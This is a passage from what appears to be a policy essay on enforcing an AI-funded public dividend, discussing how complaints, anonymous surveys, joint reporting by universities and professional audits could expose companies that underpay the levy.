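When many people can see a breach, it is likely to be exposed even if each person is unlikely to complain. If a fund fails to pay 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of complaining, the chance that somebody complains is above 99.99 per cent. But a dividend can also be too small because a company hid its profit. If the fund pays out everything it receives, its payments will match its published accounts, and citizens will have no sign that the company owed more.

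The invented company used a licence fee to cut its levy by $6 billion. If the levy paid for a dividend to 300 million people, each would lose $20. They could not discover this from their bank accounts, much as Ugandan patients struggled to work out why a clinic had no medicines. Officials with access to the licence contract have to find this kind of breach.

**Gaining enough to act.** If someone has not received a $1,000 dividend and a two-hour complaint has an even chance of getting it, they can expect to gain $500 on average by complaining. Two hours spent on a complaint about the licence fee might recover $20 for them at best, and only if their complaint made the difference. Most people would leave that complaint to others, as the villagers in Java did with the missing rock. A public-interest group with access to the contract could pursue it for them.

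People who live beside a noisy data centre have a stronger reason to act, as do universities with reserved compute. But each resident may still hope a neighbour will do the work, so paying one resident to keep the records would help.

Complaints about an AI dividend have to reach someone who can order payment. Alaskans noticed the cut to their 2016 dividend, but that did not restore the money. The Chinese trial suggests that complaints should also be public, because a regulator can ignore a private one without anyone noticing.

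A university may not want to report the only company that can supply the chips it needs. The company could retaliate by slowing the university's service or refusing to renew its contract, and might blame a shortage. Universities could protect themselves by complaining jointly, or the authority could read the company's scheduling records so that no university had to come forward.

An anonymous survey would let a data centre's neighbours report problems more safely. The city, rather than the operator, should send it to randomly chosen addresses and receive the answers. If the operator chose which residents to survey, it could pick those with jobs at the site, much as the neighbourhood heads in Java seem to have picked the project's supporters.

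Professional auditors should therefore check transfer prices and chip use, under the safeguards that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Affected people could still add pressure once the auditors publish findings that the public can understand. A regulator could send every resident a yearly card stating the dividend they should receive, how much each company has paid, and how much is in dispute. The dividend figure would work like the Indonesian rice card. The figures on disputed sums would have an effect only if somebody feared the public's reaction, as the village heads did before an election.
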